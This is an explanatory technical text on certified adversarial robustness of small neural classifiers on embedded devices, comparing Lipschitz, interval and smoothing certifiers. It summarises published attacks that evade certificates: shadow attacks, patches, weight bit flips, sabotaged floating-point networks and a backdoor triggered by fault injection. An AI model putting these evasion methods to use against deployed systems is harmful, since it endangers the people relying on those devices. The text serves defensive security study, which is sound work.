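Suppose the network and its check take 20 milliseconds, and the fallback sends the image to a server, which takes two seconds. If 5% of inputs fail the check, the average time per input is 120 milliseconds. If an attacker makes every input fail, the average is over two seconds, and a battery sized for the first case may not last. The designer should therefore choose a fallback that the device has enough time and energy to use on every input. For example, a door lock can stay locked, and a fault detector can raise an alarm, although an attacker may want to cause false alarms.

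Sometimes a weaker proof is enough. Leino and Fredrikson's *Relaxing Local Robustness* defines two less strict versions of local robustness for problems where forcing a separation between classes is unnatural, such as classifying a photograph that contains two kinds of object. Similarly, a device could accept an input if every class the attacker can reach leads to the same action.

### What each check costs

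| Check | Work for each input | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | about two extra passes | proof, for changes to every value |
| Lipschitz margin test | one comparison per rival class | proof, usually for Euclidean distance |
| Randomised smoothing | thousands of noisy passes | statistical, usually for Euclidean distance |
| Exact search | unpredictable | proof or counterexample, if it finishes |

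Besides the extra passes, an interval check needs about twice the working memory, because the device has to store a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. It works well only on a network trained with IBP, since interval bounds prove almost nothing about one trained with MTL-IBP. The main advantage of an interval check for an 8-bit network is that the proof can cover the integer code directly.

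Exact search is poorly suited to a device that has to answer on time. Even with certified training, the search on CNN7 left some images undecided after 1,000 seconds. The fastest exact checks, on binarised networks, took a few hundredths of a second, but Jia and Rinard ran them on a far larger computer than a microcontroller.

### The Lipschitz margin test

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If the device has a Lipschitz constant for the margin, it can certify an input from the scores it has already computed.

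The derivation uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, written $\|x' - x\|$. The operator norm $\|W\|$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Two inputs at distance $d$ are therefore at most $\|W_1\|\,d$ apart after the first layer's weights, and the constants cancel in the difference. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Repeating this for every hidden layer multiplies the norms. The margin is the last hidden layer's output weighted by $w_y - w_j$, the difference between two rows of the final matrix, plus a constant. So

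$$|m_j(x') - m_j(x)| \le L_j\,\|x' - x\|, \qquad L_j = \|w_y - w_j\| \prod_{\text{hidden } i} \|W_i\|$$

and the answer is robust at radius $\epsilon$ if

$$m_j(x) > L_j\,\epsilon \quad \text{for all } j \ne y$$

The developer computes the constants once. A ten-class network needs 45 of them, one for each pair of classes, and the check takes nine multiplications and nine comparisons.

In the running example, the first layer lengthens every vector by $\sqrt{2}$ and the final weights have length $\sqrt{2}$, so $L = 2$. At (0, 0) the margin is 2.5, which certifies any radius below 1.25, exactly the distance to the nearest adversarial example. At (−1, 0) the margin and the certified radius are the same, but the nearest adversarial example is 2.25 away. Because $L$ is set by the steepest part of the network, the certified radius is smaller than it could be where the network is flat. Training therefore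 has to keep the constants small, just as IBP training has to keep the boxes tight.

Euclidean radii are not comparable with the per-value radii used for the other checks. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.3 allows one MNIST pixel to change by 76 grey levels, but if all 784 pixels change equally, each can change by only $0.3/\sqrt{784}$, or less than three grey levels. For CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 0.141 is too small to cover a one-grey-level change to every value. The mismatch is much smaller for a device that reads only a few sensors.

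### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

A run-time certifier is a program, and a bug in it can produce false certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote one in Dafny, a language whose tools check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. They started from a 2021 training method called globally robust neural networks, or GloRo, which comes with its own certifier, and found three faults in that certifier's code:

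- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a small number while calculating operator norms, which made the norms too small for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the answers unchanged. GloRo then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the digits it had called robust.
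- The code certified any input for which all the scores were equal, at every radius. A white-box attacker can find such inputs by gradient descent.
- With extremely small weights, floating-point rounding turned the constants into zero, so every input passed.

The method itself had a further weakness. GloRo estimates operator norms by power iteration, which approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. It replaces a matrix $M$ with $M^\top M$, which squares the operator norm, and repeats this $n$ times to get $M_n$. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never less than the operator norm, so

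$$\|M\| \le \|M_n\|_F^{\,1/2^n}$$

For the first layer of the running example, the bound is 2 at the start, 1.68 after one step and 1.54 after two. After eleven steps it agrees with the true value of 1.414 to three decimal places.

They tested three fully connected ReLU networks without added constants:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Hidden neurons | 1,024 | 1,664 | 1,536 |
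| Weights | 216,000 | 399,000 | 1.8 million |
| Euclidean radius | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Natural accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Time to compute the constants | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 19 hours |

The first two networks would fit on many microcontrollers at one byte per weight. Certified accuracy was at most 0.22 points below GloRo's unverified figure. Each check took about 8 milliseconds on a laptop, mostly regardless of network size, while other methods took 10 milliseconds to 7.3 seconds on similar networks. The CIFAR-10 result is weak because of the network rather than the certifier. More advanced architectures had reached 78.1% at the same radius, with unverified code.

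### Allowing for rounding

The certifier of Tobler and colleagues uses exact fractions, but its proof assumes that the network does too. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that the constants are not conservative enough to absorb the network's rounding errors. Murray found false certificates for all three networks, though only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search around the certified test images found none at the radii in the table.

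A malicious supplier can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the real signal. Natural accuracy fell by only 0.07 points, and the verified certifier still passed 9,549 of the 10,000 digits. Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of them, so those certificates were false. The same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

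A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can make the output jump however close two inputs are. Murray instead subtracts an allowance from the margin $\hat m_j$ that the device computes:

$$\hat m_j(x) - L_j\,\epsilon - (E_x + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0$$

$E_x$ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the received input $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds it everywhere in the ball. Both are needed because the argument converts the computed margin at $x$ to the exact one, follows the exact margin from $x$ to the attacked point, and then converts back to the computed margin there. Murray calculates each bound layer by layer from the matrix norms, the size of the input and the number format.

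The allowance reduces certified accuracy by different amounts. The table adds EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, and HIGGS, a physics dataset with 28 measurements per example. In the column headed "measured", Murray tightened the allowance by also running each input in 64-bit arithmetic:

| Test | Exact arithmetic assumed | With allowance | Measured | Time per input, with allowance |
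|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 2.0 ms |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 3.8 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 5.7 ms |
| EMNIST | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 3.5 ms |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | 4.1 ms |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its images have many values, which increases rounding errors, and its radius is small, which reduces the tolerance $L_j\epsilon$. An EMNIST network with the same hidden layers lost less than a point.

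The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and certified nothing on the sabotaged networks. Murray has machine-checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it. The certifier calculates the CIFAR-10 constants in 20 seconds instead of many hours. GPUPoly, a verifier based on linear relaxation, took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card.

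These times come from a laptop, and all the networks use floating point. With 16-bit floating point, the method certified nothing. An 8-bit integer network adds exactly but rounds coarsely after each layer, so it would need its own error allowance, and Murray did not test one. Until someone does, interval bounds are the safer choice for integer code.

### Smoothing on small devices

Randomised smoothing replaces the network's answer with a vote. The device adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common class. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the vote's winner is constant within a Euclidean radius of

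$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $p$ is a lower bound, above one half, on the winner's share of all possible noisy copies, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The method works with any network, but nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so the device estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance of error. If that chance is 0.1% per input and every copy gets the same class, 100 copies give a radius of $1.5\sigma$ and 100,000 give $3.8\sigma$. At that error rate, a device that checks one input per second could overestimate $p$ about 86 times a day and still meet its stated confidence.

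Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, put the usual number of copies at 10,000 to 100,000. They tried to avoid most of this work. Their method runs the network once, uses its derivatives to estimate how noise would move the last layer's features, and fits a simple probability distribution to the resulting class probabilities. It then draws its 100,000 samples from that distribution, without running the network again. They timed both methods on two small computers:

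| Device and network | Standard smoothing | Laplace-bridged smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s |
| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s |

The speed-up is real, but the certificates are doubtful. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, with $\sigma = 0.5$, Lin and colleagues report these certified accuracies:

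| Euclidean radius | Standard smoothing | Laplace-bridged smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 85.4% |
| 0.25 | 4.8% | 83.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 75.2% |

Both columns are meant to describe how the same kind of network votes on noisy images. Standard smoothing measures those votes directly, and with 100,000 samples its estimates of $p$ are accurate to about half a percentage point. If the correct class rarely wins the real vote, a method that certifies that class for 85% of images must be approximating the vote badly.

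The likely cause is that the method treats the network as linear around the input, which is reasonable only for small noise. Noise of this strength on 3,072 values has a typical length of about 28, while a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 29, based on Murray's figures. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on one part of the approximation error, with an unspecified constant, but they don't subtract any error from $p$. Their radius is therefore an estimate, and a device should not treat it as a certificate.

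Standard smoothing with noise training remains valid and certified 51.8% at a radius of 0.25 in the same comparison. But both test devices have gigabytes of memory. On a microcontroller that takes 50 milliseconds per pass, 100,000 copies would take about 83 minutes. Running 100 copies would take five seconds, which might suit a sensor that reports once a minute if a small radius is enough.

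## What can an attacker who has the weights still do to a certified model?

An attacker with the weights can run the same verifier as the developer to find out whether the network is provably robust at a given input, and at what radius. They then know not to search inside a certified ball, and can instead look for inputs without a certificate, make changes that fall outside the ball, or tamper with the device. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) lists six kinds of attack on machine-learning systems: adversarial inputs, backdoors, poisoned training data, theft of the model, malicious hardware and side channels. A robustness certificate addresses only some adversarial inputs and none of the other five kinds of attack.

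### Inputs without a certificate

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, known attacks defeat the best certified network in *CTBENCH* on about 11 of every 100 photographs. No robustness proof covers those photographs, so an attacker can wait for one like them or arrange for the camera to capture one.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that no attack within the certified radius $\epsilon$ can push a network's average accuracy below its certified accuracy. The theorem assumes that inputs from different classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart, and that the attacker alters inputs from the same distribution as the test set. If the attacker also chooses which object to put in front of the camera, the distribution changes and the bound no longer applies.

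A newer proposal has the same limitation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a small calibration set to bound how often certification would fail on test inputs, instead of certifying every input. This saves a lot of computation, but an attacker can deliberately choose inputs for which certification would fail.

### Changes larger than the radius

The attacker can also change an input by more than the certified radius, and a large enough change can produce a wrong answer that passes a robustness check. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this to several kinds of certified network, including ones trained with CROWN-IBP. Their "Shadow Attack" makes large changes that still look natural and moves the image so far into the wrong class that the network gives the wrong label to the whole ball around it.

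In the running example, the margin is $2.5 - \max(0, x_1+x_2) - \max(0, x_1-x_2)$, and an attacker can get a wrong answer past the check by moving the input far enough. Suppose the device checks a radius of 1 and the true input is (0, 0). If the attacker sends (3, 0) instead, the margin is −3.5 there and at most −1.5 everywhere within 1 of that point, so the check passes even though the answer is wrong.

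The network is robust at (0, 0) up to a radius of 1.25, and that ball can't overlap a ball of radius 1 where every answer is wrong. To get a certified wrong answer, the attacker therefore has to move some input value by more than 1.25 + 1 = 2.25. In general, if an input is robust at $\epsilon$ and the device also checks at $\epsilon$, no change of up to $2\epsilon$ can produce a certified wrong answer.

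### Rotation, light and weather

Rotating a digit by a few degrees turns some pixels at its edges from black to white, which is a larger change than a small certified radius allows. Brightening a photograph by ten grey levels hardly changes how it looks, but it exceeds a limit of two grey levels at almost every pixel.

These changes have few unknowns, however. A rotation has only one, the angle. A verifier can compute the range of values each pixel takes over a small range of angles, pass those ranges through the network, and split the angles further if the bounds are too loose. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents a verifier for rotation and scaling that is between 60 and 42,600 times as fast as earlier ones. It is fast enough to use during training, and the paper also verifies a network for autonomous driving. All this work happens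 before deployment, so it adds no computation on the device.

Fog has no such simple formula. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a second network, a generator, to turn a clean image into altered versions, with a few numbers controlling the alteration. They connect the generator to the classifier and verify that no setting of those numbers within a given range changes the class. They obtained proofs for scale, brightness, contrast and blur on MNIST, and for brightness and fog on CIFAR-10. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, which excludes real fog that it never learned to imitate.

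### Patches and stickers

A sticker can change a few pixels by any amount. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) adapted interval bound propagation to this attack in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. For each position of the patch, they let the pixels underneath take any value from 0 to 1, keep the others fixed, and calculate a lower bound on the margin. They then use the lowest bound across all positions. A 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image.

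| Test | Patch | Undefended: natural | Undefended: under attack | Certified training: natural | Certified training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 × 2 | 98.4% | 80.1% | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| MNIST | 5 × 5 | 98.5% | 3.3% | 92.9% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 | 66.3% | 25.4% | 48.6% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 5 | 66.5% | 0.4% | 33.9% | 24.9% |

The smallest network has two narrow convolutional layers and 256 hidden neurons, so it would fit on many microcontrollers. Training on every patch position took 8 to 56 hours of GPU time. Training on ten random positions per step took less than an hour, but certified accuracy was 3 to 11 points lower. A network with 17 million weights reached 51.9% certified accuracy for the small patch on CIFAR-10.

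The same approach works for scattered pixels. With four changed pixels anywhere in an MNIST digit, a fully connected network had 90.8% certified accuracy.

Uncertified patch defences did badly when Chiang and colleagues retested them. One had 78% accuracy on ImageNet against an attack that ignored the defence, and 14% against an attack that took it into account.

Some defences certify images that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides any possible patch, and compares the model's answers. It certified 35.1% of ImageNet images with adversarial patches 16 pixels wide. The method is too slow for a microcontroller. It certifies an unaltered image only if the answer stays the same under every combination of three masks. With 36 masks, that means running the model on about 7,800 masked images,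 which takes six and a half minutes at 50 milliseconds each.

### Interference with the sensor

A laser can blind part of a camera, and loud sound can shake the tiny mass inside an accelerometer so that it registers false motion. The certificate covers any interference that keeps the input within the certified radius, whatever the cause. But a saturated sensor can be wrong by its whole range, which may put the input outside that radius.

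If there are only a few sensors, a developer can directly verify the case where one sensor takes any value and the others stay near their readings, repeating the proof for each sensor. The proof can succeed only if the remaining sensors carry enough information to determine the answer.

### Changing the network instead of the input

A certificate assumes that the device runs the network the developer verified. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines an attacker who flips bits in the stored weights. For example, flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight can change it from 85 to −43.

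One verifier gives the attacked weight a range that includes all its possible altered values, then computes bounds as usual. If the bounds are inconclusive, it passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver. The tests covered six small MNIST networks with 8,000 to 52,000 parameters, on 20 unperturbed images each. Flipping a single well-chosen bit could change the answer in 69 of the 120 cases, and the verifier proved the other 51 safe. More than 99% of the parameters were harmless, but an attacker who has the weights can search for the vulnerable ones. Computing the bounds took 30 to 352 seconds per case on average. The networks store integer weights but calculate in floating point, so the proofs don't exactly apply to code that calculates in integers.

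An attacker with physical access can also disturb the calculation while it runs. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection in Embedded Neural Networks* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches on an ARM Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller. The researchers first planted a backdoor in the network, as a dishonest supplier might. The network behaves normally until a fault produces a particular pattern in its hidden layers, and then it gives the attacker's chosen answer. The attack doesn't change the input, so a verifier that examines only inputs would not find the backdoor. The paper also describes an earlier attack on the same kind of chip that needs no backdoor. It skips part of the output calculation, so the network assigns every input to the first class.

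Certified training does not protect against either attack. The usual protections are signed firmware, checks on the stored weights and hardware that detects glitches.

### When does the box describe a real attack?

An $\ell_\infty$ ball models an attacker who can change every input value independently, but only slightly. This fits someone who edits a digital file or alters data between the sensor and the processor, but it fits badly when the attacker can act only on the physical scene. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the common objection that this threat model is too weak, because real attackers need not keep their changes small, and also too strong, because they rarely control every value.

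Researchers originally chose a small radius because a change that people can't see shouldn't alter the model's answer. Many embedded devices work unattended, so nobody would notice a larger change either. For these devices, the radius has to be based on the changes an attacker can physically make.

| Input | A box describes | A box misses |
|---|---|---|
| Image pixels | edited files, faint noise | stickers, shadows, a turned camera |
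| Audio samples | an added sound of limited loudness | echoes, loud sounds |
| Spectrogram features | data altered after feature extraction | many changes to the sound itself |
| Motion readings | limited interference with the sensor | a sensor worn at another angle |
| Heart signals | electrical noise of limited voltage | slow drift, a loose electrode |

Turning a wrist sensor by 20 degrees, for instance, can move about a third of the force of gravity from one axis to another. That change is large but depends only on the angle, so a proof over a range of angles would suit it better than a proof over a box of sensor readings.

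### From sound samples to features

Many embedded models receive features instead of the raw signal. An audio model may receive a spectrogram, which records how much energy a sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time. To certify the model against changes to the sound, the developer has to know how much those changes can alter the features.

Take a slice of 400 samples, each between −1 and 1, and an attacker who can change each sample by at most $\epsilon = 0.001$. To measure one frequency $k$, the device multiplies the samples by a cosine wave and adds them up. (A real spectrogram also uses a sine wave, which this example leaves out.) This is a layer of fixed weights, so the radius grows as it does in interval bound propagation:

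$$a = \sum_{n} \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k n}{400}\Big)\,x_n, \qquad r_a = \epsilon \sum_n \Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k n}{400}\Big)\Big| \approx 0.64 \times 400 \times 0.001 \approx 0.25$$

The device then squares the result, adds a tiny constant of 0.000001 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and takes the natural logarithm. For a loud tone and a quiet one that line up with the cosine wave, this gives:

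| Tone | Amplitude | $a$ | Range of $a$ | Feature | Range of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 0.1 | 20 | 19.75 to 20.25 | 5.99 | 5.97 to 6.02 |
| Quiet | 0.001 | 0.2 | −0.05 to 0.45 | −3.2 | −13.8 to −1.6 |

The same attacker can move the loud feature by about 0.03 and the quiet one by more than 10, because a change of 0.001 per sample can cancel the quiet tone completely. No single radius on the features fits both, since one large enough for the quiet feature would probably make certification hopeless, and one that fits the loud feature would leave quiet sounds unprotected.

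Giving each feature its own range solves this problem, but the resulting box is still too large because it allows every frequency to move by the full amount at once. Moving one frequency that far uses about four-fifths of the attacker's available energy, so no attacker can do it to two frequencies at the same time.

A developer can treat feature extraction as the first layers of the network and verify everything together, so that the verifier keeps track of the shared samples. The verifier then has to bound squares and logarithms as well as ReLUs. Adding a larger constant before the logarithm also helps. With 0.1 instead of 0.000001, the quiet feature's range shrinks from about 12 to 1.1, but the model can no longer distinguish very quiet sounds.

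Features of motion signals vary in the same way. If each accelerometer reading can be wrong by up to 0.01 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, the average of a hundred readings can be wrong by up to 0.01 g. But at 100 readings a second, the rate of change between neighbouring readings can be wrong by up to 2 g per second. For heart signals, a device may locate the beats and measure the time between them. A small change near the detection threshold can add or remove a detected beat, so the measured interval can jump by a whole beat.

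### The case against certificates as security

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and may provide "more security theater than actual security". They warn that words such as "certified" and "guarantee" suggest complete protection, so an organisation might drop other safeguards. A certificate for one measure of distance gives little protection against an attacker who uses another, and current certified radii are often too small to rule out changes that people can't see. They also object that researchers test on a few standard image sets and seldom report the resources each method needs in a way that helps users choose between them.

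They also warn, based on an attack by much the same group, that certificates can help attackers. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used a model's own certificates to guide the search for adversarial examples. The attack's median change to the input was more than 10% smaller than that of comparable attacks. Most of the tests used randomised smoothing, but one used an MNIST network certified with interval bounds. That test compared the attack only with PGD, and neither was fully tuned. The attack does not break any certificate, because every adversarial example it finds lies outside the certified radius.

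The position paper makes several recommendations:

- Show certificates only to people who have trusted access to the model.
- Report time, memory and how well the work runs in parallel, so that users can compare methods.
- Test on data from real applications, and explain what a given radius means there.
- Certify against the changes that a real attacker would make, including ones that no $\ell_p$ ball describes.
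- Develop open, audited code, and treat a certificate as one part of an organisation's risk management.

### How well do the arguments hold up?

An attacker who has the weights can compute the certificates, so keeping them secret does not help. The developer should assume that the attacker knows every certified radius. Secrecy makes more sense for a model on a server, where an attacker sees only what the server returns.

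Cullen and colleagues' worry about false confidence is plausible, but they support it with an analogy to privacy guarantees and give no data on people who use certified models. They consider the reply that partial protection is still an improvement, and answer that overselling it could make users complacent. That is a reason to describe certificates accurately, which a developer could do in one sentence: "No change of up to two grey levels per pixel alters this answer." Their demand for audited code has stronger evidence, since researchers have found serious faults in a published certifier. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) adds that one recent method trains at reduced precision, so the validity of its certificates depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

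Mangal and colleagues, writing two years earlier, defend $\ell_p$ robustness as a necessary but not sufficient requirement, since a model that fails after a tiny change to its input is hardly ready for a security-critical task. They also argue that methods for $\ell_p$ balls carry over to other attacks. The rotation and patch defences support this claim, since both adapt the same bounds. Robustness itself carries over less reliably, as the *CTBENCH* tests on corrupted images showed.

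In theory, if the classes are far enough apart, some function with a small Lipschitz constant is accurate, robust and certifiable with little computation. The theorem that proves this doesn't show how to train a network that computes the function, or whether one would fit on a microcontroller, and current certified networks still lose a lot of accuracy.

The best argument for certificates is that their guarantee holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet. Certificates also make a supplier's claim easier to check. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that a single counterexample within the certified radius refutes a certificate, while one more adversarial example doesn't refute an empirical figure such as 72%, which already allows for failures.

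Both sides agree on the mathematics. A certificate is worth having within its limits, but a security plan that relies on it alone has large gaps.

### Certified or adversarial training for a model that will leak?

Adversarial training gives higher natural accuracy than certified training and, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, higher accuracy under known attacks, but it does not prove that the model is robust. Once the weights leak, an attacker can take as long as necessary to develop a better attack and use it on every device that runs the same model.

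A rough calculation shows when the proof is worth its cost. In *CTBENCH*, the adversarially trained network had 88.67% natural accuracy, and the certified one had 78.82% natural and 64.41% certified accuracy. Suppose that attackers alter a share $q$ of all inputs within the radius, and that a future attack reduces the adversarially trained network's accuracy on those to $A$. The certified network is sure to be right more often if

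$$78.82\,(1-q) + 64.41\,q \;>\; 88.67\,(1-q) + A\,q$$

If $A$ is 50%, this requires attackers to alter more than 41% of inputs. Even if the future attack always succeeds, so that $A$ is zero, they would have to alter more than 13%. Adversarial training is the better choice for a device that attackers rarely target and where each mistake does little harm, such as a camera that counts visitors.

An attacker may need only one success to open a door lock, so average accuracy is the wrong measure. Certified training suits a lock better, but only if the device also checks each input and stays locked when the check fails. Without that check, the attacker can present an input that has no certificate. Training the network so that the check takes little compute lowers natural accuracy further, and many false rejections have to be acceptable for this use.

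Certified training is also the better choice for easy tasks such as MNIST, where it lowers natural accuracy so little that there is hardly any reason to give up the proof. It suits devices that will run for years without updates too, provided the radius matches what an attacker can do.

To defend against stickers or rotations, the developer has to train against those changes specifically, whether or not the resulting robustness is proved. If attackers can rewrite the firmware, neither certified nor uncertified training helps, and the money is better spent on protecting the device.
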